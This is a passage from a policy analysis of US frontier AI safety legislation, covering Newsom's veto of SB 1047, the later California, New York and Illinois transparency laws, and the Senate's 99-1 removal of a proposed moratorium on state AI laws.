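On 13 September, two weeks before the veto, Google gave $107,500 to the campaigns of 39 legislators and the lieutenant governor. None of that money went to Newsom.

Filings are also a poor measure of access, because a phone call from a trusted friend costs nothing and doesn't appear in them. According to Lovely's *Lies and deception*, Andreessen Horowitz hired one of Newsom's closest advisers as a lobbyist. Transformer's *Gavin Newsom has caved to the billionaires* named him as Jason Kinney. KQED reported that OpenAI hired its first lobbyist in Sacramento, the state capital, that spring.

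### What voters thought

Supporters and opponents of the bill each commissioned polls that favored their side. In August, the polling firm Bold Decision surveyed 1,005 likely voters for the California Chamber of Commerce, which opposed the bill. In *California Statewide Survey regarding AI*, Rosenblatt (2024) reported that 28% supported the bill and 46% opposed it. The question included warnings that small start-ups might have to pay tens of millions of dollars in fines if they disobeyed "state bureaucrats", and that companies might leave California. It did not mention catastrophic risks, or that the bill applied only to developers spending very large sums on computing.

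The sponsors' polls, by contrast, showed support for the bill. Economic Security Project Action's *New YouGov National Poll Shows 80% Support for SB 1047* (2024) found that 80% of American voters wanted Newsom to sign it. The question described power failures and biological weapons but omitted the bill's possible costs.

The Artificial Intelligence Policy Institute (AIPI), a think tank that favours regulation, wrote the questions for the best poll on the bill with Dean Ball, a researcher who was sceptical of it. The questions mentioned both the risk of attacks using AI and the possible harm to open-source developers. AIPI's *2.5x More Voters Support SB1047 than Oppose it* found that 62% of 1,018 likely California voters supported the bill and 25% opposed it. Even among Republicans, 53% supported it. AIPI's *SB 1047 Survey* (2024) found similar results in July, with 59% in support and 20%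 opposed.

Most Californians liked the bill after hearing it described, but that doesn't mean they would punish Newsom for vetoing it. AIPI itself said that AI was less salient than other political issues, and pollsters didn't ask in any of these polls whether SB 1047 would change anyone's vote.

### Newsom's reasons

In his *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024), Newsom objected to the bill's design but agreed with Wiener that California could not wait for a catastrophe. He wrote that developers must adopt safety protocols and that bad actors should face severe, enforceable consequences. He also accepted that California might have to act alone if Congress did not.

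Newsom's main objection was that the bill selected models by size and cost. He argued that a smaller, specialised model might be just as dangerous, and that the public would then have a false sense of security. The bill did have this limitation. A state agency could have changed the computing threshold from 2027, but the $100 million minimum cost could change only with inflation, so covering a dangerous model that cost less would have required an amendment.

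Newsom's stated objection, that regulating only the largest models could give the public a false sense of security, seems unlikely to have decided the veto. Astral Codex Ten, a blog that published an account of the fight from anonymous supporters, observed that nobody was opposing the bill for regulating too few small models. Opponents had demanded guarantees that small companies would be exempt. A year to the day after the veto, Newsom signed SB 53 (2025), which also selects models by the computing power used to train them. SB 53's lighter duties might reduce the burden a crude threshold places on companies, but they would not reduce the false sense of security.

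Newsom also objected that the bill ignored how people use a model. He wrote that it applied strict standards to "even the most basic functions", regardless of whether a system made critical decisions or handled sensitive data. Regulating uses makes sense for something like hiring software, where the harm depends on what an employer does with it, but less sense for the disasters SB 1047 was meant to prevent. A terrorist seeking help with a pathogen will not follow rules for high-risk uses, so the developer has to test for the danger.

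Finally, Newsom wanted rules based on better evidence about where AI capabilities were heading, and he cited guidance that the federal AI Safety Institute was developing. SB 1047 already directed developers to consider that guidance and required the state's audit rules to be consistent with it. Still, his objection was reasonable, since nobody could show in 2024 that 10^26 operations was the right threshold, though the same objection could be made to almost any rule for models that don't exist yet.

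The veto message does not mention open-source software or legal liability, although both were central to the industry's campaign and most of the fight over the bill was about them.

### Industry pressure or a bad bill?

Many supporters concluded that the stated reasons were a pretext. Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in his newsletter, thezvi, that Newsom had done what he thought would help his presidential ambitions. Mowshowitz accepted that Newsom might sincerely have thought the bill harmful, but didn't believe that Newsom had found it insufficiently comprehensive.

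Plenty of circumstantial evidence points to pressure on Newsom. He has been close to the technology industry since his years as mayor of San Francisco, and Marc Benioff, the chief executive of Salesforce, is godfather to his oldest child. More than half a dozen technology executives and investors each gave over $100,000 to his campaign against a 2021 recall attempt, including the investor Ron Conway, who opposed SB 1047. Representative Nancy Pelosi, who is close to Newsom, also publicly opposed the bill. Less than two weeks before the veto, Newsom said that with a bill like this the outcome "depends on who the last person on the call was".

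Yet Newsom was willing to sign other bills that the industry opposed. That same month he signed a law limiting addictive social media feeds for children, over the opposition of trade groups that represent Meta and Google. He also signed 17 AI bills, on subjects such as deepfakes and the disclosure of training data. None of these laws placed duties on frontier developers comparable to those in SB 1047, so they don't show how he would treat a bill the industry feared more.

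Newsom may not have needed persuading to veto SB 1047. Politico's *Gavin Newsom and Silicon Valley quash AI safety effort* (2024) called the veto one of his least surprising decisions of the year. He had long warned against overregulating technology, and had twice vetoed bills to require human operators in self-driving trucks. California also relies on income tax from wealthy residents, so its budget depends on how well the tech industry does. A governor who worries about that revenue has reason to protect AI companies even without lobbying. Drago and Laine describe the same kind of dependence at the national level.

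The best evidence for deciding between these explanations would be a record of Newsom's private views before and after donors and politicians called him, but none is public. Knowing what he asked Wiener to change would also help, because a governor who likes a bill's aim but not its design can request amendments while the legislature is still sitting. When Newsom vetoed the second truck bill that same weekend, he said he had offered amendments and the bill's supporters had refused them. His veto message on SB 1047 mentions no such offer. This counts somewhat against the idea that he wanted a better version of the bill, though he may have raised his concerns privately.

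The best available evidence of why Governor Newsom vetoed the bill is his later decision to sign SB 53. But that law demanded much less of companies than SB 1047, so he could have signed it either because he favored lighter rules on principle or because he wanted rules the industry could accept.

The main reason Newsom gave in his veto message was probably not decisive, but it doesn't follow that donors were. Most plausibly, he already believed strict rules could hurt California's most important industry, and the people with the easiest access to him told him that this bill would. He could have believed it sincerely. The bill also had real flaws that he didn't write about, above all in its treatment of modified open-source models, and a fair-minded governor might have vetoed it for those.

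### Why the legislature did not override him

Overriding the veto required two-thirds of each chamber, or 27 of 40 senators and 54 of 80 Assembly members. Thirty senators had voted for the bill, which was enough, but only 48 Assembly members had, six short of the threshold. Another 16 Assembly members had not voted.

The calendar made an override even harder. The legislature had finished its regular session at the end of August, and the deadline for an override was 30 November, with an election in between. It had also not overridden a governor for more than four decades. The procedure is routine. The California State Senate's *Senate Supplemental File* (2025), for example, lists a vetoed bill under the question of whether it should become law despite the governor's objections. But an override would have required Democrats to defy a governor of their own party who was promising to work with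 them on another bill.

When Newsom vetoed the bill, he also announced plans for a working group on AI safeguards and chose Li as one of its leaders. Teri Olle, the director of Economic Security California, found it ironic to give this job to outspoken critics of the bill. Li answered that it would be stranger to design safeguards without the experts who build AI. Wiener suggested that he would return to the subject the following year.

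### One official's blocking power

The industry lost every floor vote on SB 1047, but once the bill had passed, its opponents only needed to persuade Governor Gavin Newsom to veto it, and many of them already knew him. Their power to block the bill came less from what they spent in 2024 than from relationships they had built over decades, long before anyone got rich from AI. Astral Codex Ten makes much the same point about the supporters' defeat, noting that their movement had not existed for that long. The veto is therefore good evidence that frontier developers and their investors could block a strong safeguard in 2024, but poor evidence that AI had increased their ability to do so.

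A governor can also block a bill just by threatening to veto it. Pluribus News reported that Governor Ned Lamont of Connecticut had killed an AI bill this way, while Governor Jared Polis of Colorado had signed one.

A governor who vetoes one bill can sign the next, and a new governor may decide differently. In the meantime, sponsors have an incentive to write bills the current governor will accept. Ball suggested splitting SB 1047 into smaller bills, covering subjects such as audits, whistleblower protections and transparency requirements. Wiener had won a majority for all of them together, but Newsom did not say in his veto message which ones he would sign.

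## What safeguards did states pass after the veto, and how strong are they?

A year after vetoing SB 1047, Newsom accepted parts of it in SB 53, a transparency law for frontier developers that he signed on 29 September 2025. New York followed with the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025, and Illinois with the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act in July 2026. The three laws share much of their wording. None includes SB 1047's core provision, which would have forbidden developers to release dangerous models.

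### California: SB 53

Li, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment, and Jennifer Tour Chayes of the University of California, Berkeley, led the working group that Newsom announced with the veto. According to Inside Global Tech's *California Frontier AI Working Group Issues Final Report on Frontier Model Regulation* (2025), the group published a draft in March 2025 and its final version on 17 June. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) recommended more transparency, a system for reporting incidents, protection for whistleblowers and independent evaluation of models. It argued that developers know more than anyone else about the risks of their own models, and that legislators should not let them keep this knowledge to themselves, as tobacco companies had done with what they knew about smoking. Disclosure would also produce some of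 the evidence that Newsom had found missing in 2024.

Wiener used SB 53 to put these recommendations into law. The final text, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), has two tiers of requirements. Any developer that trains a model with more than 10^26 operations must publish basic facts about each new model and report serious incidents to the state, and must not make materially false statements about catastrophic risk. Developers that also had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year must publish a "frontier AI framework" describing how they test for catastrophic risks and what they do about them. These larger developers must also summarise their risk assessments whenever they release a model, and send the state confidential summaries of the risks from models they use internally, normally every three months.

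The law counts a risk as catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading human control.

SB 53 requires each large developer to write its own safety rules but sets no standard for how safe a model has to be. The attorney general can seek a fine of up to $1 million if a developer breaks its rules. A developer may change its rules if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days.

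Earlier drafts of SB 53 were tougher. One would have required annual outside audits from 2030, a date legislators chose to give the young auditing industry time to grow. In early September 2025 legislators removed the audits. They also cut the top fine from $10 million to $1 million, raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million, and took contractors out of the whistleblower protections. They removed the attorney general's power to update who is covered, and a state department may now only recommend changes to the legislature. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection wrote in its official analysis, *SB 53* (2025), that the bill was narrowed to "address opposition concerns".

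At least two of these changes went against the experts' advice. The working group had stressed independent evaluation and warned that thresholds based on a company's size could miss small developers of risky models, such as the Chinese company DeepSeek. Three business associations, led by the California Chamber of Commerce, quoted that warning in opposing the bill and argued that it should cover dangerous models whoever makes them. They had read the report correctly, though many opponents of SB 1047 had demanded exemptions for small companies the year before.

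The Senate gave SB 53 its final approval on 13 September by 29 votes to 8, according to LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025). SB 1047, a far stricter bill, had passed by 30 to 9, so the concessions seem to have won over few senators. But Newsom, who had vetoed SB 1047, signed this one. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), a critique from an advocacy group, quotes him saying that the bill "does a little, not enough". The law took effect on 1 January 2026.

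### New York: the RAISE Act

New York's legislature passed a much stronger bill in June 2025, sponsored by state senator Andrew Gounardes and Assembly member Alex Bores, who later ran for Congress. According to Hunton's *New York Passes the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*, the bill barred large developers from deploying a model that created an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", meaning at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion of damage. This was in substance the central rule of SB 1047, which California's legislature had also passed. The California committee's comparison of the New York bill with SB 53 lists fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones.

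Governor Kathy Hochul had until the end of the year to sign or veto the RAISE Act. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* describes another option open to New York governors. The governor can negotiate "chapter amendments" with the sponsors and legislative leaders, sign the bill as it stands, and have the legislature pass the agreed changes the next year. In practice, this lets a governor rewrite a bill that has already passed.

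Hochul made full use of the option. Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025) reports that her opening proposal copied SB 53 almost word for word. Legislators would not accept it, she treated it as her best offer, and the talks stalled for a time. Legislators eventually won some concessions, and Hochul signed the bill on 19 December 2025. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) quotes her signing memo, which objected that the bill imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity". "Unreasonable risk" is indeed vague. Courts routinely apply similar standards in negligence cases, but they have had centuries of accidents to learn from, and nobody knows yet what reasonable care looks like for a frontier model.

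Hochul signed the amendments on 27 March 2026, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) replaces the original article with a new one that omits the rule against deploying dangerous models. The amendments also moved the start date from 90 days after signing to 1 January 2027.

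New York's legislators won several provisions that California's did not. Developers must report a serious incident within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California, and a repeat violation can bring a $3 million penalty. A new office in the Department of Financial Services, which the developers pay for, will administer the law. That office may be the most important provision, because it can write rules and add reporting duties without going back to the legislature. Unlike California's SB 53, however, the final text has no whistleblower protections.

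The sponsors' press release, the New York State Senate's *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law* (2025), cites a growing consensus that the "policy window to address severe risks may close soon", and Bores spoke of a "narrow window". The sponsors also said that lobbyists and venture capitalists had spent millions trying to kill or weaken the bill. But the release supports its warning with forecasts about dangerous AI systems, not forecasts of lobbyists getting stronger, so the sponsors thought the window might close at least partly because of the technology.

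### Illinois: outside audits

Illinois legislators had several AI bills to choose from in 2026. The *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (2026) would have protected developers from liability for critical harms they did not cause intentionally or recklessly, provided they published a safety protocol and a transparency report. Representative Daniel Didech introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Public Safety and Child Protection Transparency Act*, which combined outside audits with rules for chatbots.

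The bill that became law, SB 315, moved quickly once it had its final text. Digital Policy Alert's *Organisational requirement in Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB0315)* shows that senators replaced the whole text of an older bill and passed the new version on 21 May, and that the General Assembly completed its work on the bill on 29 May. Governor JB Pritzker signed it on 6 July 2026 (Dougherty, 2026).

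Most of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* comes from the two earlier laws. It has California's definitions and whistleblower protections, and New York's 72-hour deadline and larger fines for repeat violations. It contains no liability shield and leaves people's existing rights to sue unchanged.

Under a new requirement, each large developer must hire an outside auditor every year to check whether it has complied with the law's transparency rules, which include following its own safety framework. Neither party may have a financial interest in the other, and the developer may not tie the auditor's pay to the result. The auditor gets access to unredacted documents and must assess the developer's internal controls. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report within 30 days of receiving it. Because the auditor's required task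 is to check compliance, a developer could pass by faithfully following a weak safety framework.

Most of the law takes effect on 1 January 2027, and the frameworks and audits follow on 1 January 2028, according to Wilson Sonsini. Legislators estimate that Illinois, California and New York make up about 40% of the US market for AI. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* (2026) calls the result "essentially a national framework". That is plausible, because a developer gains little by writing a different safety plan for each state.

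Other states have been more cautious about auditors. Virginia's legislators considered a licensing system for organisations that verify AI safety, but the law they passed in 2026 only orders a study of the idea, as the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* notes.

### The three laws compared with SB 1047

| | SB 1047 (California, 2024) | SB 53 (California) | RAISE Act (New York, as amended) | Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (Illinois) |
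|---|---|---|---|---|
| Status | Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024 | In force since 1 January 2026 | Starts on 1 January 2027 | Starts on 1 January 2027; frameworks and audits a year later |
| Who is covered | Developers of models that took more than 10^26 operations and $100 million to train, and of some fine-tuned versions | Developers of models that took more than 10^26 operations; most duties apply only above $500 million in revenue | As in SB 53 | As in SB 53 |
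| Duty to prevent harm | Take reasonable care; do not release a model that poses an unreasonable risk | None, but large developers must follow their own frameworks | As in SB 53 | As in SB 53 |
| Publication | Safety plan, with sensitive parts removed | Framework, and a report on each new model | As in SB 53, but the framework must go into detail | As in SB 53, plus the audit findings |
| Incident reporting | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Within 72 hours, or 24 if lives are in imminent danger | Within 72 hours, or 24 if lives are in imminent danger |
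| Audits | Every year from 2026 | None | None | Every year from 2028 |
| Maximum penalty | 10% of the cost of training computation, then 30%, if a violation causes harm or an imminent risk | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million per violation |

The biggest loss was SB 1047's duty of care, which would have let a court judge whether a developer's precautions were good enough. Under the three new laws, a court can instead judge whether the developer published its plan, told the truth and kept its promises. The California and New York laws mention due care only in their introductory findings, which are unenforceable, saying that "collective safety will depend in part on frontier developers taking due care".

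The penalties also shrank. For a model that cost $1 billion to train, SB 1047 would have allowed a fine of up to $100 million for a first serious violation. SB 53 allows $1 million, which is at most 0.2% of a large developer's annual revenue. Newsom had called for severe consequences for bad actors in his veto message, and a fine of this size is hardly severe. The two fines are not directly comparable, though, because SB 1047 reserved its largest fines for violations that hurt someone or were about to, while a developer can incur the new fines by failing to publish a document. The business associations complained that $1 million was excessive for what might be a paperwork error.

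All three laws count the theft of a model as a critical safety incident only if it results in death or injury. If a foreign intelligence service stole a developer's most dangerous model, the developer would not have to report the theft under these provisions until someone was hurt. California's legislators narrowed the definition in the same round of amendments that removed the audits.

### Where the companies stood

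Anthropic supported SB 53. In a letter reproduced by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, it said the bill would "formalize practices that Anthropic and many other frontier AI companies already follow", and that without a law, competition could push developers to cut back their safety programmes and disclosures. That risk is the best argument for a law that mostly describes existing behaviour, since companies can drop voluntary practices whenever they become expensive. The argument also suits Anthropic's interests, because it already pays for these practices.

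The committee's list of supporters and opponents of SB 53 does not include OpenAI, Google or Meta, which had all opposed SB 1047. Trade associations opposed the bill instead. The Chamber of Progress, the Silicon Valley Leadership Group and others opposed it outright. The California Chamber of Commerce, TechNet and the Computer & Communications Industry Association opposed it unless legislators made further changes, such as adding a 60-day period to correct violations before any fine. The committee cautioned that some groups might not have updated their positions after the September amendments.

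The record in New York is vaguer. Andrews's *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill* attributes the changes to a conflict between industry pressure and the sponsors' wish for stronger rules. In their press release, the sponsors blame "tech lobbyists and venture capitalists" but don't name any company.

OpenAI and Anthropic both supported the Illinois bill, the Daily Herald reported, and it passed with broad support from both parties. OpenAI had argued in 2024 that these rules should come from the federal government, but by 2026 it was backing a state law with mandatory audits. It may have come to see some merit in state rules, or it may have found these ones easy to accept.

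### What is known about compliance

Only SB 53 has been in force long enough to produce any evidence of how well it works, and there is little of it. The most specific criticism comes from *Congress Should Do Something* by Charlie Bullock (2026), a legal researcher who works on AI safety. He points to xAI, whose founder, Elon Musk, often warns that superintelligent AI could destroy humanity. The company meets its obligations with a "barebones" framework that describes its precautions briefly and in general terms. Bullock sees no realistic way for California to require as much detail as xAI's competitors provide.

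The law even gives a company a reason to write a vague framework, because a promise to run a particular test before every release is easier to break than a promise to take risks seriously. In February 2026 a watchdog group accused OpenAI of violating SB 53 by not keeping to its own safety commitments when it released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model. OpenAI told Fortune (2026) that it was "confident in our compliance". Whoever was right, a vaguer framework would have left OpenAI less open to the accusation.

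The alarm also came from an outside group. Three months earlier, Americans for Responsible Innovation had argued that the state has no systematic way to verify compliance and would have to depend on journalists, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. But SB 53's new whistleblower protections cover only employees whose job is to assess or manage these risks. The state's first summaries of incidents and whistleblower reports are due on 1 January 2027 and will be anonymous.

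Audits are the natural remedy, but Bullock doubts that the Illinois version will work. Developers choose and pay their auditors, so auditors may compete by being lenient. Illinois has given no agency explicit power to write detailed rules for auditors, and Bullock thinks the state lacks the expertise to supervise such technical work. New York's new office can write rules and could demand fuller frameworks, but he expects practical and constitutional limits on a state financial regulator's power over software companies in California. He still thinks SB 53's light touch is good on the whole, and he describes the state laws as an important foundation for federal ones.

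### Did the industry lose or win?

One argument that the industry lost is that supporters of safeguards had to change the law in each of these states. Baumgartner and colleagues found that people trying to change policy usually fail, even with plenty of money, but these supporters succeeded three times in just over nine months. The laws also got stronger over time. New York shortened the reporting deadline and tripled the fine for repeat violations, and Illinois kept both changes and added the audits that California had dropped ten months earlier. If the window for safeguards were closing quickly, the later laws should have been weaker.

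The opposite reading is that the laws fall short of what their supporters originally wanted. Two legislatures voted to ban the release of models that pose an unreasonable risk, but Newsom vetoed one ban and Hochul removed the other by rewriting the bill. By Anthropic's account, leading companies already largely followed the rules that did pass. It is also hard to call a law a defeat for OpenAI or Anthropic when both supported it. This outcome fits Bos's model, in which cautious bills pass because opponents have less reason to fight them.

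Mild laws alone do not prove industry power. A legislature that does not yet know what to require can sensibly begin by requiring information, as Collingridge's advice would suggest, and the working group made a respectable case for doing so. But the working group also wanted independent evaluation, and legislators removed the audits from SB 53 because opponents objected, a reason their own committee recorded. Public documents rarely show industry influence more clearly. The evidence from New York is weaker, since Hochul may have preferred California's approach without industry prompting.

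New York and Illinois copied most of California's text, and once companies had to comply in California, complying with the second and third versions cost them much less. The three laws are therefore not independent victories. All three governors were also Democrats. The laws provide little evidence of what could pass in a Republican state, or over the united opposition of frontier developers.

On balance, supporters could get more in 2026 than in 2024, when they won both chambers in California but got no frontier safety law. This slightly favours the view that the window for safeguards is still open. The industry was as able to block a real duty of care in December 2025 as in September 2024, and there is no sign that this ability had grown. Illinois is not evidence either way, because SB 315 contained no such duty. The audits it requires are the strongest safeguard that any of the three states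 has enacted, but they do not begin until 2028, so opponents have more than a year to persuade Congress to override the requirement before it takes effect.

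## Why did the 2025 moratorium on state AI laws fail 99 to 1?

Congress came close to making state frontier safety laws unenforceable before any governor had signed one. The House of Representatives passed a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws in May 2025, and the Senate removed it on 1 July by 99 votes to 1. The moratorium failed because Republicans disagreed about it. They held 53 of the Senate's 100 seats, so four of them could defeat it by voting with the Democrats, and by the last night at least five were ready to. Most of the other Republicans seem to have voted against it only once they could see that it would lose.

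### The ban in the House budget bill

Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a conservative-leaning think tank, first proposed a moratorium in 2024, according to the Associated Press (*How a GOP Rift Over Tech Regulation Doomed a Ban*, Broadband Breakfast, 2025). In May 2025 Republicans on the House Energy and Commerce Committee added one to President Trump's tax and immigration bill. Fortune (2025) reported that the clause surprised people who follow the industry and outraged state governments.

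For ten years, the clause would have barred states and cities from enforcing any existing or new law that regulated AI models, AI systems or "automated decision systems". IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, noted that the drafters exempted state laws that impose criminal penalties before the House voted. That exemption would not have covered the frontier safety laws that California, New York and Illinois later passed, because those laws rely on civil fines, so the states could not have enforced them until 2035.

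The House passed the bill on 22 May by 215 votes to 214 (Hendrix and Lima-Strong, 2025, *US House Passes 10-Year Moratorium on State AI Laws*). The vote is weak evidence of what members thought of the moratorium, because it took up only a few lines of an enormous bill. Representative Marjorie Taylor Greene of Georgia said afterwards that she hadn't known it was there and would have voted no. Her no vote would have defeated the bill, though Republican leaders might then have dropped the clause or won over someone else.

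### Turning a ban into a budget measure

Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, because without them a minority can prolong debate indefinitely. Republicans were using reconciliation, a procedure that needs only a simple majority. Under the Byrd rule, every provision of a reconciliation bill must relate directly to the budget. The Senate parliamentarian, an official who advises on procedure, judges whether a provision qualifies.

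Because a ban on state laws neither raises nor spends federal money, Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chaired the Senate Commerce Committee, attached the moratorium to a $42.5 billion programme that pays states to extend broadband internet. His bill would have given the programme another $500 million for AI infrastructure and other projects, and required states to stop enforcing their AI laws in exchange for money.

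| Draft | Length | Which states it bound | Main exemptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| House, 22 May | 10 years | All | Laws with criminal penalties; laws that make AI easier to deploy |
| First Senate draft, 5 June | 10 years | States taking broadband money, or all states, depending on the reader | Laws that make AI easier to deploy |
| Revised Senate draft, late June | 10 years | States taking part of the new $500 million, according to Cruz | The same, plus general laws on subjects such as privacy and child safety |
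| Cruz–Blackburn deal, 29 June | 5 years | States taking part of the new $500 million | The same, with general laws on children and performers' likenesses named, if they put no "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI |

The first Senate draft was unclear about whether the ban applied to every state or only to those that took broadband grants. Privacy Daily's *Paul Joins Growing Republican Senate Opposition to AI Moratorium Proposal* (2025) described it as a condition on the grants, while *Moratoriums and Federal Preemption of State Artificial Intelligence Laws Pose Serious Risks*, from the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, described it as a ban on all states. Cruz tied the ban more closely to the grants after the parliamentarian raised concerns. The Texas Tribune (2025) reported that the provision was still under review on 27 June. The parliamentarian then approved it for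 at least the second time, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Conservatives, Little Tech, and Business Leaders Voice Support*, a release from Cruz's side. Cruz declared the matter settled.

But the change that satisfied the budget rules created two political problems. First, a state could now keep its AI laws by refusing the money. Split evenly, $500 million comes to $10 million a state, and California or New York might well have given that up. Poorer states would have found it harder to refuse, so the final version of the ban might have applied mainly to the states that regulated AI the least.

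The other problem was broadband funding. Democrats said that a state enforcing an AI law could lose its share of the whole $42.5 billion, while Cruz said that only the new money was at stake. The text of the last draft, in the Congressional Record (2025), gives some support to each side. A state that took none of the $500 million was not at risk. But if a state took some and then enforced an AI law, federal officials could withdraw "grant funds" from it, and the draft doesn't limit that term to the new money. This gave senators from rural states a reason to worry about the provision even if they had no view on AI.

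### The five-year deal and its collapse

Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Republican from Tennessee, had planned an amendment to strike the moratorium. On Sunday 29 June she agreed to a compromise with Cruz instead. The moratorium would last five years, and states could still enforce laws that protect children online or a person's name, image, voice and likeness. The exemption for voice and likeness mattered in Tennessee, where the music industry is a large employer and the 2024 ELVIS Act protects performers against AI imitations of their voices. Axios (2025) reported Blackburn as saying that the new terms would protect what states like hers had achieved.

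The exemptions covered general laws only if they dealt with AI "without undue or disproportionate burden", and opponents of the deal objected to that condition. In a letter quoted in the Senate Commerce Committee's *What Others Are Saying About the Blackburn-Cruz AI Moratorium Amendment*, more than 130 organisations argued that recent child-safety laws burden AI systems by design, since legislators wrote them to deal with harms from algorithms. Companies could then challenge almost any of these laws in court. Americans for Responsible Innovation said that even the ELVIS Act might fall. The committee's Democratic staff published this collection, so it contains only critics, but their reading is reasonable because nobody could have known before a lawsuit which burdens were disproportionate.

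Blackburn also faced pressure from her own side. Steve Bannon, once Trump's chief strategist and now a populist broadcaster, was among those who contacted her office in anger, according to Woolf's *How MAGA learned to love AI safety*. On Monday evening she withdrew from the deal. She said the provision could let large technology companies keep exploiting "kids, creators, and conservatives", and that Congress should pass its own protections for children and privacy before blocking the states' protections.

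Cruz told the Senate that his deal "would have passed easily" and that Trump had called it a terrific agreement. He blamed outside interests, including the Chinese government, Governor Newsom and the head of a teachers' union, and withdrew the compromise. Because many colleagues preferred not to vote on the matter, he suggested striking the moratorium by voice vote, which doesn't record how each senator voted. Blackburn, who had offered the amendment with the Democrat Maria Cantwell, asked for a recorded vote. Cruz voted to remove his own provision. Only Thom Tillis of North Carolina, who had just announced that he would not run again, voted against removing it.

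### Who opposed the ban, and what they wanted to protect

Seventeen Republican governors and 40 state attorneys general were among the moratorium's opponents, according to Cantwell's account of the vote, the Senate Commerce Committee's *Senate Strikes AI Moratorium from Budget Reconciliation Bill in Overwhelming 99-1 Vote*. They were defending their own authority. In a letter, the governors, led by Sarah Huckabee Sanders of Arkansas, Trump's former press secretary, endorsed his aim of American dominance in AI but refused to give up the power to protect their citizens. More than 260 state legislators also objected. Angela Paxton, a Republican state senator in Texas, complained that her legislature had just passed a law to protect children from AI, then adjourned, and would not meet in regular session again for two years.

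Child-safety groups wanted to keep laws like that one. PBS reported that parents whose children had died after being harmed online lobbied senators in person or by letter. Musicians and other performers wanted to keep control of their voices and faces. Unions were concerned about jobs. The International Longshore & Warehouse Union said the ban would stop states from protecting its 40,000 dockworkers and others from unregulated automation. Road-safety campaigners wanted states to be able to regulate driverless cars.

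Populist conservatives were decisive in the Republican Senate. Many of them distrusted technology companies because they believed social media firms had suppressed conservative speech during the pandemic and around elections. Mike Davis, a conservative activist, went on Bannon's show and urged viewers to call their senators and reject what he called an "AI amnesty". He said he also texted Trump, advising him to stay neutral. The Heritage Foundation, the best-known conservative think tank in Washington, also opposed the moratorium. Senator Rand Paul of Kentucky objected because he didn't like the federal government telling states what to do about anything.

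AI safety groups wanted states to remain free to regulate the most capable models. California's legislature was still considering SB 53, and New York's had just passed the RAISE Act. But in the last days the groups argued mostly about laws protecting children and performers. This was sensible lobbying, since those were the laws wavering senators cared about. Greene came closest to the argument about advanced AI when she wrote that nobody knows what AI will be capable of in ten years, so tying the states' hands could be dangerous.

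A coalition this broad is hard to win over as a whole but fairly easy to split, which is what the exemptions in the five-year deal were meant to do. If Cruz had offered them without the wording about burden, child-safety groups and performers might have been satisfied, and Blackburn might have stayed. The ban would still have covered a law that makes frontier developers publish safety plans, because such a law regulates AI specifically. The coalition protected the states' power to pass laws like that, though few of its members had joined for that reason.

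### What the 99 votes measure

Four days before the vote, the Texas Tribune listed Blackburn, Paul, Josh Hawley of Missouri and Ron Johnson of Wisconsin as the ban's most ardent Republican opponents. The Markup (2025) also described the Republican opposition as a handful. All 47 Democrats and allied independents voted to strike the ban, so these four Republicans were enough for a 51-vote majority. Susan Collins of Maine, who co-sponsored the final amendment, was a fifth Republican opponent.

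The count was much closer while Blackburn supported the deal. If Hawley, Paul and Johnson had been the only Republicans against it, the Senate would have split 50 to 50, and Vice President JD Vance could have broken the tie in its favour, as he did for the whole bill later that day. If Collins had also opposed it, the deal would have failed by one vote. The deal may therefore have had a chance, though it is doubtful that it would have passed "easily", as Cruz claimed. Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network, a group that opposed the ban, told Woolf that around one in the morning everyone "sort of realised that the votes weren't there".

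After that, a Republican who voted to keep the moratorium would have upset governors and grieving parents for nothing. Lopsided votes are common in these circumstances. Earlier the same night, Senator Joni Ernst reminded her colleagues that the Senate had once voted 100 to 0 to stop paying unemployment benefits to millionaires, and that the proposal never became law. The Center for American Progress, which had fought the moratorium, warned fellow opponents not to read the result as near-unanimous opposition to preemption. It blamed the defeat on poor drafting and the convoluted design that the budget rules required. That explanation is incomplete, since Paul and the governors would have disliked a well-drafted ban too, but it fits Blackburn, who said she could accept preemption once Congress had protected children and privacy.

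The 99-1 vote should therefore count as a narrow defeat for the industry, which had strong allies. The moratorium was a top priority for Microsoft and Meta, according to Bloomberg Government's *Senate Votes 99-1 to Strip AI Provision From Trump’s Tax Bill* (2025). David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI, and Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, publicly backed it, and the leaders of both chambers initially supported it. In the older disputes that Baumgartner and colleagues studied, existing policy usually changed within two years if the administration wanted it to. But Trump was less committed than his staff. After the Senate removed the provision, the White House said only that he fully supported the bill the Senate had passed.

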